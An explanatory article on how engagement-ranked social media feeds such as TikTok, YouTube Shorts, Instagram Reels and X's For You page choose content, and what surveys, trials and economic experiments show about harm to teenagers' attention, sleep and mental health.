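# Algorithmic recommender systems and harm to young people's attention and mental health

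## What are recommender systems, and what harms to young people are at issue?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large stock by predicting how the user will respond. Shops use these systems to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. On social media they produce the feed, the stream of posts or videos an app shows. Since the mid-2010s the largest platforms have ordered their feeds mostly by predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and returning to the app. Teenagers are among the heaviest users of these feeds, and researchers, courts and regulators have been trying to establish whether the feeds damage their attention and mental health.

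Suppose a fourteen-year-old opens TikTok on the bus to school. The app plays a short-form video, a clip of a few seconds to a few minutes, and starts another when she swipes. She watches a goalkeeper's saves to the end, swipes away a recipe after one second, and sends a joke about teachers to a friend. The software records all three responses and uses them to choose the next videos, so by the time the bus arrives she is seeing more football and no recipes. This is a personalised feed, because its order depends on her past behaviour. A feed that showed the newest posts first, from accounts she had picked, would be non-personalised. The software has many responses to use, since the median TikTok user views about 90 videos a day, according to earlier research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025).

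### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Ranked feeds are older than TikTok. Facebook began ordering its News Feed by algorithm in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The age of the Instagram algorithm is here*. YouTube originally built its recommendations to produce views, which rewarded videos with lurid preview images that people clicked on and then abandoned. In March 2012 it began to favour videos that kept people watching, and it also counted the videos they watched next.

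In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) argued that if people watched more, they were "happier with the content they've found", and that more watching also meant more revenue. The first claim is an assumption, and much of the later dispute depends on whether it is true. YouTube itself seems to have come to doubt it. According to a spokeswoman cited by Fortune (2019), a 2016 change made recommendations "focus on satisfaction", which the company gauged from viewer surveys as well as from likes, dislikes and shares.

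Instagram showed posts in time order until 2016. In March of that year, Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announced that the app would rank posts by the user's likely interest, the user's relationship with the poster and how recent the post was. Instagram explained that people were missing 70 percent of their feeds. Owen (2016) reported that the new order had reached all users by June. At first, Instagram only changed the order of posts and still included everything from the accounts a person followed.

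In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to pursue "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content (Fortune, 2018). *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connecting with people and less consuming media alone. According to Axios, the company would judge success less by time spent and more by engagement such as comments. Facebook was therefore still relying on measured behaviour, but of a different kind.

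After all these changes, Facebook and Instagram still centred on friends and accounts that users had chosen. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, instead built its main screen, the For You page, around predicted interest. The page selects from all the videos on the app, regardless of who made them. By early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used TikTok each month, and they spent over 70% of their time in the app on that page. These figures come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a competition ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were virtually indistinguishable and that this was deliberate.

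Content from friends then became a small part of what people see. In January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on it. The share of Instagram time spent on Reels had more than tripled over the previous two years. These figures cover adults as well as teenagers. They also helped Meta, which was arguing in its defence that it competes with TikTok and YouTube. But they come from the company's internal records, and the judge accepted them after a trial of more than six weeks. Besides the algorithms, the court attributed the change to faster mobile data, outdated friend lists, and people's growing preference for private messages over public posts.

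### How many teenagers, and for how long

In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, Faverio and Sidoti (2025) report on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center. About nine in ten use YouTube, at least six in ten use TikTok and Instagram, and 55% use Snapchat, an app for messages and short videos. The survey also asked how often teens use five platforms, and 36% said they are on at least one of them "almost constantly".

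People are poor at estimating their own screen time, so it helps to compare these answers with measured use. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), from the British online-safety regulator Ofcom, used tracking software on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, for 28 days each. It added comparable data on 15- to 17-year-olds from the research firm Ipsos.

| Platform | US, 13–17: use it daily (Faverio and Sidoti) | US, 13–17: "almost constantly" | UK, 13–14: minutes a day per user (Ofcom) | UK, 15–17: minutes a day per user |
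|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 76% | 17% | 37 | 89 |
| TikTok | 61% | 21% | 34 | 58 |
| Instagram | 55% | 12% | 21 | 42 |
| Snapchat | 46% | 12% | 109 | 45 |

For the British averages, Ofcom counted anyone who opened an app even once in the month as a user, which lowers the figures, and it did not track televisions or games consoles. Use also varies widely between children. Among TikTok users aged 8 to 14, the heaviest quarter averaged 91 minutes a day and the lightest quarter less than one minute. If feeds do harm people, the harm may well be mostly among the heaviest users, and an average over all teenagers would barely show it.

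### The harms at issue

Six possible harms recur in the research. Watching a lot of short videos may weaken young people's ability to concentrate on something slower, such as a book or a lesson. Scrolling at night takes time from sleep. Heavy use may cause or worsen depression and anxiety. Seeing many idealised faces and bodies may make teenagers dislike their own. Feeds may show self-harm content to people who never looked for it, and that content is sometimes disguised. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai that presented self-injury as "dimple art". Some teenagers also develop problematic use, which they find hard to control and which interferes with sleep, school or relationships.

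Teenagers report some of these harms much more often than others. In *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) report that 37% of teenage TikTok users think the app hurts their sleep and 29% think it hurts their productivity. Only 9% think it hurts their mental health, while 19% think it helps and most see no effect. Among these teenagers, 28% say they spend too much time on TikTok, while 44% of parents of teenage TikTok users say their child does.

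These answers are probably better evidence about sleep than about mood. A teenager knows if she was on her phone until one in the morning, but she cannot easily tell whether her low mood came from TikTok, school or nothing in particular. Children can at least report where they saw harmful content. In the surveys behind Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 11- to 17-year-olds named personal feeds more often than any other route (35%), though harmful content here includes bullying and hateful posts as well as self-harm.

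### The statistics behind the dispute

Researchers in this field use many different questionnaires, so they convert results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out a group's scores are. If teenagers average 70 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, with an SD of 15, and their scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them score between 55 and 85. An effect of 0.2 SD on this scale is 3 points.

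A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two measures move together. Surveys of social media and wellbeing might report, say, r = -0.2. To see what that looks like, take 200 teenagers and divide them into the 100 heaviest and the 100 lightest users. With no correlation, about 50 in each group would fall in the lower half for wellbeing. With r = -0.2 it is about 56 of the heavy users and 44 of the light ones. The difference is real, but plenty of heavy users are doing well, and screen time alone would tell a doctor little about any one patient. (The square of r gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, here 4%.)

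An effect of 0.05 SD is smaller still. It equals three quarters of a point on the imaginary scale, enough to move a typical teenager from the 50th percentile to the 48th. A change that small would be unnoticeable in a single child, but it can matter across a population. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off for depression on a questionnaire. If the whole bell curve shifts up by 0.05 SD, that share rises to about 10.9%, which is 9 more teenagers in every thousand. An average effect of 0.05 SD could also come from an effect of 0.5 SD on one teenager in ten and no effect on the rest.

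None of this arithmetic establishes what causes what. One reason is confounding, in which a third factor drives both measures. For example, a hypothetical study includes 100 teenagers from troubled homes, of whom 60 are heavy users and 30% are depressed, and 100 from calm homes, of whom 20 are heavy users and 10% are depressed. Within each kind of home, heavy and light users have the same rate of depression. In the combined group, 25% of heavy users are depressed, against 17% of light users, even though the app has no effect on depression.

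Depression may also lead teenagers to scroll more, which is called reverse causation. Suppose 20 teenagers in a group of 100 become depressed for reasons unrelated to scrolling, withdraw to their bedrooms and go from two hours of scrolling a day to four, while the other 80 stay at two. A survey will then find that depressed teenagers scroll twice as much as the rest. Following the same people over time can show which change came first, but it does not remove confounding.

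A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers assign volunteers to two groups at random, so that troubled homes and low moods are about equally common in both, and ask one group to give up an app for some weeks (a deactivation experiment). If that group then averages 73 on the wellbeing scale and the other averages 70, the estimated effect of giving up the app is 3 points. But with 100 people in each group, a gap of 3 points could easily arise by chance, and a simple trial needs more than 6,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A small trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real one.

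When researchers cannot assign people to groups at random, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that divides them in a similar way. Suppose an app opens in one town a year before it opens in another. Over that year, depression rises from 10% to 13% in the first town and from 10% to 11% in the second. The extra 2 percentage points are an estimate of the app's effect, provided depression would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the app. Disputes about such studies usually start with that assumption.

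### Three different claims

People who argue about teenagers and social media often confuse three claims. The weakest is that heavy use is associated with poor mental health, which a good survey can establish. A stronger claim is that social media causes some of the poor mental health, and showing this requires trials or natural experiments. The third is that the recommendation algorithm in particular causes it. Testing that requires comparing people who all keep using the app, some with a personalised feed and some without.

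A deactivation experiment cannot by itself separate the effects of an app's feed from those of the rest of the app, because people who leave the app also lose its messages, group chats, bullies and advertisements. Surveys of "time on social media" have the same problem. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that British 13- and 14-year-olds who use Snapchat spend more time on it than users of the same age spend on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. It also found that children mostly use Snapchat to communicate, while they use TikTok and Instagram mainly for scrolling and short videos. Much of what these surveys measure at that age may therefore be messaging.

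The second and third claims are sometimes hard to separate. If better recommendations extend an hour of scrolling to two and the extra hour comes out of sleep, the algorithm has done harm even though every video was innocuous. The third claim can still be true even if social media as a whole has no average effect. If messaging friends raises a teenager's wellbeing by 0.05 SD and the feed lowers it by the same amount, a trial that removed the whole app would find no change, but replacing the feed while keeping the messages would leave her better off.

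## How does a feed decide what to show next?

When a teenager swipes, the recommender system has to pick the next video from millions in a fraction of a second. Comparing them all carefully would take too long, so the system first makes a quick, rough selection, then ranks the few hundred remaining items more slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the large platforms differ little in how they do this. X (2026), formerly Twitter, matters less to teenagers than TikTok or YouTube, but it has given the fullest public account by publishing code for its For You feed, with notes on each stage.

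### From millions of posts to one

X first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and other responses, and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from those accounts. To find posts from accounts she doesn't follow, X uses one neural network to turn her history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another to turn each post into an embedding. A user and a post with similar embeddings are a likely match. The software measures the match by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

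Suppose the first number in each embedding stood for football and the second for cooking. A football fan might have the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a goalkeeper clip (0.8, 0) and a recipe (0.1, 0.9). For this fan, the clip scores 0.72 and the recipe 0.18. Real embeddings contain hundreds of unlabelled numbers, which the software learns from users' behaviour.

Before ranking posts, X removes those that are too old, that the user has already seen, that come from accounts she has blocked or that contain words she has muted. A larger model then estimates the probability of 15 different responses to each remaining post, including liking it, replying to it, sharing it, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. It bases these estimates on the user's history and on how similar people responded to similar posts.

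These predictions are poor for any single post because people are not that predictable. According to Narayanan, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. But a system that predicts slightly better than its rivals, billions of times a day, will still hold more attention.

The next step turns the predictions into one number per post:

score = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

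Here *a* stands for an action such as liking or sharing, P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and wₐ is a weight that sets how much the action counts. On X, blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The software learns the probabilities from data, while the company largely chooses the weights based on what it wants from its feed. For watch time, a system can use the predicted number of seconds instead of a probability.

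An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A girl's feed can show her either a friend's clip of a school concert or a stranger's video of an argument in a car park. A like is worth 10 points, a share 40, and each second of watch time 0.05. If the system predicts a 20% chance that she will like the concert clip, a 5% chance that she will share it, and 8 seconds of watch time, the clip scores 10 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.4.

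| | School concert | Car park argument |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Predicted chance of a share | 5% | 1% |
| Predicted watch time | 8 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Score at 0.05 points per second | **4.4** | 2.15 |
| Score at 0.2 points per second | 5.6 | **5.9** |

When the company raises the weight on watch time to 0.2, the argument moves ahead of the concert, even though the girl's tastes and all the predictions about her are unchanged.

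Sorting by score alone would fill the feed with a few favourite accounts, so X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. It describes no similar penalty for repeating a topic. The ranking model also scores each post without reference to the others, so the ten highest-scoring posts can all be about the same topic. A final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts, and the company adds advertisements.

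A feed also has to experiment, because showing a user only what she already liked would never reveal her other interests. Narayanan singles out TikTok for how much it experiments. Whatever the user does in response, including swiping away, becomes training data for the model. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves records of more than half a million videos.

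### Three formulas from 2016 to 2021

YouTube began favouring watch time in 2012. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system for doing this, in which one neural network gathers candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking network uses weighted logistic regression. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), a study of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, explains why this method works.

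Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that a user will click on a video's preview image. The odds, p/(1 − p), then match the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. YouTube changed the counting. Each click counted as many times as the seconds the user went on to watch, and each non-click counted once. Suppose YouTube shows N preview images and users click on k of them, and write ΣT for the total seconds they watch. The odds become

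odds = ΣT / (N − k) = (ΣT / N) / (1 − k/N) = E[T] / (1 − k/N)

where E[T] is the average watch time per image shown, with zero for every image that nobody clicked. Users clicked on only about 1% of the images, so 1 − k/N is about 0.99 and the odds nearly equal E[T]. With 1,000 images, 10 clicks and 300 seconds watched per click, the odds are 3,000/990, or 3.03, and the true average is 3.00 seconds.

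Ranking by these odds therefore means ranking by expected watch time. A documentary that 1% of people click on and watch for five minutes has an expected watch time of 3 seconds per person shown it, so it ranks above a video with a lurid thumbnail that 3% click on but leave after 10 seconds, which averages 0.3 seconds.

In January 2018, Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions", which scored a longer list of actions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) later called it one of the biggest changes Facebook had made to its algorithm. According to leaked internal documents reported by the Texas broadcaster KVIA, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, which needed only a few words of text, was worth 30. A 1% chance of such a comment therefore counted as much as a 30% chance of a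 like. Facebook also adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting.

According to KVIA, Facebook arrived at these numbers by running experiments in which some posts got extra likes and others extra comments. It then estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. So the "meaningful" interactions were, to a fair extent, the ones that got people to post again.

Narayanan reports that Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that widely shared posts were more likely to contain misinformation. By that September, an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan suspects that this undid much of the benefit of these changes, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he concedes that the leaked documents are inconclusive.

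TikTok's formula became public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of the New York Times reported on an internal document titled "TikTok Algo 101". An employee had leaked it out of concern that the app was pushing users towards sad content. Gizmodo could not get a copy, but noted that TikTok had confirmed it was authentic. In slightly tidied notation, the formula was

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

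*What Makes TikTok Tick* reads P as a predicted probability, E as an estimated time and V as the value TikTok places on each response. On that reading, the formula is the same weighted sum as X's, with different actions. The Times gave no numbers for V, so readers could not tell whether a few extra seconds of watching outweighed a like. The document called the formula highly simplified. It said the score served the "ultimate goal" of more daily active users, which TikTok pursued by optimising for time spent and for whether people came back.

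According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, TikTok might also penalise categories a user had already watched that day, to avoid boring her, and it marked down videos that begged for likes. The penalty for repeated categories could also interrupt a run of videos about dieting or sadness. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who commented on the document for the Times, said most of what he had seen "seems pretty normal".

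### Why short video suits the method

If the formula was ordinary, TikTok's advantage probably lay in its data. In 2016, YouTube showed users a page of preview images, and they ignored nearly all of them. The system could not tell whether a user disliked an ignored video or had never noticed it. TikTok shows one video at a time, full screen, and starts it automatically. This makes clicks uninformative, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out, but every video yields a measurement of how long the user stayed. These times fall into a large group of near-instant skips and separate clusters for partial views, complete views and replays.

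The measurements also arrive quickly. Someone watching hour-long documentaries gives a clear sign of whether she likes a video only a few times in an evening, while someone watching 20-second clips can give 180 in an hour without pressing anything. In 2016, YouTube's engineers were already training on viewing data instead of thumbs-up clicks because they had orders of magnitude more of it.

The method also works for users who have no friends on the app. Facebook could do little for a new user until she had found people she knew, but TikTok can start with popular videos and work out her interests from what she watches. This suits a thirteen-year-old with a new phone and nobody to follow. According to TikTok's own documentation, whether a user finishes a video is a strong signal. People finish short videos more often, so Narayanan thinks this signal may be why clips under 15 seconds still dominated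 the app in 2023, after TikTok had lifted its limit on length.

A system that maximises watch time will drift towards long videos, because people spend longer on a three-minute video than on a ten-second one even if they like it less. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* tackled this on Kuaishou by comparing each viewing with viewings of similarly long videos. The researchers also had to adapt YouTube's method because the app had no clicks. They counted the longest 40% of viewings as positive. With that share at 40% instead of 1%, the uncorrected odds would have overstated watch time by two thirds.

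A live 24-hour trial of the new method covered 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people. Total watch time was 0.75% higher than with a simpler model, while a typical improvement at the company raised it by about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, and the trial did not measure whether users were glad to have watched more. Kuaishou adopted the method. No user would notice a gain of 0.75%, which is 27 seconds in an hour, but a company that makes many such changes can lengthen viewing considerably.

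### Learning within minutes

Engineers commonly train a model on stored data, then use it unchanged until the next training run. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system at ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok, keeps training while people use it. When a user likes or clicks on something, the software pairs that response with the information the model had when it chose the item, and trains a copy of the model on the pair. About once a minute, it updates the version that serves users with what the copy has learned.

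A complete model takes up several terabytes, too much to send every minute, so Monolith sends only the embeddings that have changed, those of users and items active in the last few minutes. The rest of the network changes slowly, and a daily update is enough. Monolith also gives each user and item its own embedding. Many earlier systems saved memory by making some users or items share one, so one person's behaviour could affect the predictions for another.

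The researchers tested whether faster updates helped by measuring, on a public set of advertising data, how often a model ranked an ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. The 79.4% rate without continuous training rose slightly, to 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, the same measure improved by 14% to 18% on each day of a week. Both tests concerned ads, and the product that Liu and colleagues name as using Monolith is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. The paper shows what ByteDance could do by 2022. TikTok may well work in a similar way, but the paper does not establish that.

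A feed can respond to what a user does before its model is retrained. X fetches the user's latest responses at every request and gives them to the model as input, so what she did a moment ago can change what she is shown next.

### How fast TikTok personalises

Researchers have studied TikTok's personalisation from outside the company in two ways. Some collect data donations, in which users download their viewing history from TikTok and share it. Others run automated accounts with a fixed behaviour and watch how the feed responds. Donations show what real people see, but a person's interests and feed shape each other, so it is hard to tell which videos resulted from the person's behaviour. Automated accounts make this easier to determine, but they are somewhat less realistic.

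In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts with interests such as yoga or forestry. TikTok identified most of those interests in under two hours, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, and the time an account spent on a video was among the strongest influences on what it recommended. Baumann and colleagues (2025), cited by Xue and colleagues, found that the feed amplified an account's interests within about 200 recommendations. The median user in Zannettou and colleagues' donated histories watched about 90 videos a day, and would take between two and three days to see that many.

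It is harder to measure how much of the feed depends on the user's behaviour. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, come closest to measuring this cleanly, though only for one topic. In January 2026 they ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week. Each account searched for two phrases about depression on the first day and scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. A language model judged whether each video concerned mental health. One third of the accounts stayed on such videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest, another third did the reverse, and the others watched every video for about seven seconds. No account liked, followed or commented on anything.

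Among the accounts that lingered, mental health videos came to make up about 45% of the feed. The share was 11% to 13% for the accounts that skipped them and 16% to 20% for those that treated all videos alike. Watching habits alone therefore decided what filled about a third of the feed. The accounts that skipped the topic still saw some of it six days after their only search, so a user can turn a topic down more easily than she can turn it off. (What those videos contained is a matter for the section on harmful content.)

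The study's design probably affects the size of these numbers. The accounts were new and had a single interest, and even a skipped video played for seven seconds, longer than many people would watch. The language model also missorted some videos, but it did so for all three groups, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

The pattern is less extreme for users with longer histories and mixed tastes. Jamie and colleagues report that Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) found the algorithm draws on a user's interests but still shows what is popular with everyone. They also note a change over time. A 2022 audit found that watching a video counted for about as much as liking it or following its maker, while a 2025 audit found that watch time was the main influence. If that is right, a teenager now shapes her feed mainly by how long she spends on each video.

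### What platforms have disclosed since 2025

The formulas leaked or published between 2016 and 2021 are out of date, and companies have since rebuilt much of their ranking systems. X announced that it had removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post matter. It replaced them with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its sister company's language model Grok-1. The transformer takes in the sequence of a user's past responses and predicts the next ones, and these predictions still go into a weighted sum. A separate service classifies posts by subject and checks them for spam and rule violations.

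The May 2026 notes did not include values for the weights. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) reports a further release in August. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists weights from X's published code: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and 20 for copying a link to the post.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a user will take that action, and it never counts the likes a post has already received. Many readers misunderstood this, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report is 468 times as large. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score at all. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.05 points and the copy contributes 0.02, so the like still counts for more.

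X is the only large social network to publish code of this kind. Researchers told Engadget that an earlier release was of little use for understanding how the platform works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The May release included a miniature two-layer trained model that outsiders can run. Running it can show how the parts fit together, but not what X would recommend to a particular fifteen-year-old.

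At a 2025 engineering conference, Devansh Tandon of YouTube explained how the company was adapting Gemini, Google's large language model, to recommend videos. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. If every video has a short code derived from its content, which YouTube calls a "semantic ID", a similar model can predict the next video from the ones a person has just watched. Engineers call such systems generative recommenders because they generate the next item directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. One likely advantage is that they can sensibly recommend a new video from its content alone, before anyone has watched it. According to AI Engineer's summary of the talk (2025), recommendations account for a large majority of YouTube's watch time and cover Shorts as well as the home page.

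YouTube also says it no longer has a fixed formula. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* quotes a company director, Beaupré, who described the aim as long-term value to the user, judged partly by surveys and by whether people return. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," Beaupré said, giving the example of a viewer who waits for a payoff that never comes. The weight on each signal varies between people and, for the same person, over time. This makes the system harder to check from outside, because there is no longer one set of weights to disclose.

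### Scrolling, autoplay and notifications

Ranking determines which item comes next, while other features control how it arrives and would work with any order, including newest first. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts a video without a tap. Notifications bring people back to the app when they are doing something else.

Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, and Narayanan thinks their expertise goes mainly into features like these. The ranking software finds patterns in behaviour and contains very little human insight about what hooks people.

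The features and the ranking affect each other. Autoplay produces the watch times that the ranking learns from. Users can swipe past a dull video in about a second, so a system that is usually wrong can still be pleasant to use. Good recommendations make an endless page harder to leave. But a company could change the features or the ranking separately. It could keep TikTok's ranking and stop the feed after 20 videos, or drop the ranking and let the newest videos play endlessly. A trial that replaces a personalised feed with a chronological one but leaves autoplay on tests only the ranking.

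Notifications also show how a short test can mislead a company. In a long Facebook experiment, sending more of them raised engagement at first, but over a year the effect reversed and people used the app less. Narayanan considers even six months too long to test most changes, and Kuaishou judged its new watch-time method after one day.

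## Why might maximising engagement harm the people engaged?

Ranking systems learn mostly from behaviour, but people act on impulse and habit as well as on considered preferences. A girl may watch a guitar lesson because she wants to learn the song, and later watch strangers argue in a car park because the video started and she didn't look away. If she watches each for two minutes, the system records the same watch time for both. A system that ranks by predicted engagement will promote both kinds of video, and if arguments keep people watching longer than lessons do, it will promote arguments more.

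Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose. YouTube made the same inference in 2012, when it treated longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier. The inference is often right, since people tend to watch what they enjoy, and a feed that ignored their behaviour would be tedious. Optimising for engagement can do much harm only if what people watch differs greatly from what they want, and the optimisation widens that difference.

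### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but a host who sees only how fast the bowl empties cannot tell the two cases apart.

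In Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model, the user has an impulsive side and a considered side. She sees one item after another, and each takes time that would be worth W to her if she spent it on something else. While her considered side is interested, an item is worth v to her on average. After each item, there is a probability q that her considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but she may not leave. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content.

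On average, her considered side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and she gains v − W from each. She then sees another p/(1 − p) items on impulse, and each costs her W. Adding the two stretches together gives

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. If nothing appeals to her impulsive side (p = 0), she sees 10 items, gains 0.5 from each and ends with a welfare of 5. If the company raises p to 0.8, she stays for 4 more items that she doesn't want, which lengthens her session by 40% to 14 items and reduces her welfare from 5 to 1. The table compares this with two other changes the company might make, again with invented numbers.

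| Feed | p | q | v | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 1.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Better and slightly moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 11 | 6 |

A company that measures only session length cannot tell the moreish feed from the one that stays interesting for longer. In the model, even a charity that wanted to make users happy would choose the wrong feed if it judged happiness by time spent. The last row shows that some moreishness can come with content people value.

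If p rises to five sixths, the session reaches 15 items and her welfare falls to zero. Above that, she stops opening the app, so her engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

This model assumes an unusually sensible user, who knows what an average visit does for her and stays away if it would leave her worse off. At worst, the app deprives her of a benefit she might have had. For her to be worse off than if the app had never existed, she must misjudge how long she will stay, have formed a habit, or lose something by staying away. Economists have looked for all three in experiments, but with adults.

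### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as habit formation, where using something now makes a person use it more later, combined with self-control problems, where people fail to keep to their own plans. They tested for both in a randomised experiment in 2020 and also discuss the results in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). About 2,000 American adults, with an average age of 34, installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok.

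To test for habit formation, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use depends partly on habit and not only on choices made in the moment.

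To test self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits on their own phones. Nobody paid them to, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. People who always stopped when they meant to would have little reason to pay for limits.

From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also kept underestimating how much they would use the apps, a mistake the sensible user in Kleinberg's model never makes.

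The 31% estimate is less certain than the measured reductions because it depends on the economic model being right. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and a feature hidden in a settings menu would have done less. The participants were volunteers, though reweighting them to resemble the American population made the estimate larger. The experiment took place before most of the growth in short-form video.

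Results were similar for participants under 30, but nobody in the experiment was under 18. Allcott and colleagues suspect that teenagers form habits more easily and are less aware of their self-control problems. They add that teenagers may gain more from the apps and may not yet have a settled view of how much use is good for them. If a thirteen-year-old has never thought about how long she wants to spend on TikTok, researchers can't compare her use with a considered preference, so they would have to judge the feed by its effects on her.

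People can also overuse something that is good for them on balance. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Such estimates of benefit usually assume that everyone else will keep using the platform, and may greatly overstate the benefit as a result.

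### Staying because everyone else does

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen to those values if other people left too. Their study, whose results they describe in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), involved more than 1,000 American college students, all aged 18 or over. They first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The answers had real consequences, because some students would later be offered a randomly chosen amount if their answers implied they would accept it.

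In one study, university students wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their TikTok accounts and $47 to deactivate Instagram, which by the usual measure makes both apps valuable. When the researchers said they would ask other participants at the university to deactivate too, the amounts fell to $39 and $37. But when the researchers asked about deactivating every participant at the university, including the student, TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this to happen, and Instagram users $6.

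These answers are consistent, because part of the $55 is compensation for being the only one to miss out. Similarly, a person at a concert may stand because the rows in front are standing, and still prefer that everyone sat down. Among users who wanted the app gone from their campus, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Students who did not use the apps were willing to pay even more than users to remove them, so the apps seem to make non-users worse off too.

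The size of the trap is uncertain. The average value users put on Instagram was close to zero, and 46% put a negative value on it, compared with 60% of TikTok users. But when Bursztyn and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. For comparison, 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps.

The trap could also exist without a recommender system. If all of a student's friends used an app that showed the newest posts first, she would be just as left out if she stayed off it. The study is therefore evidence about social media as a whole, and much weaker evidence about ranking.

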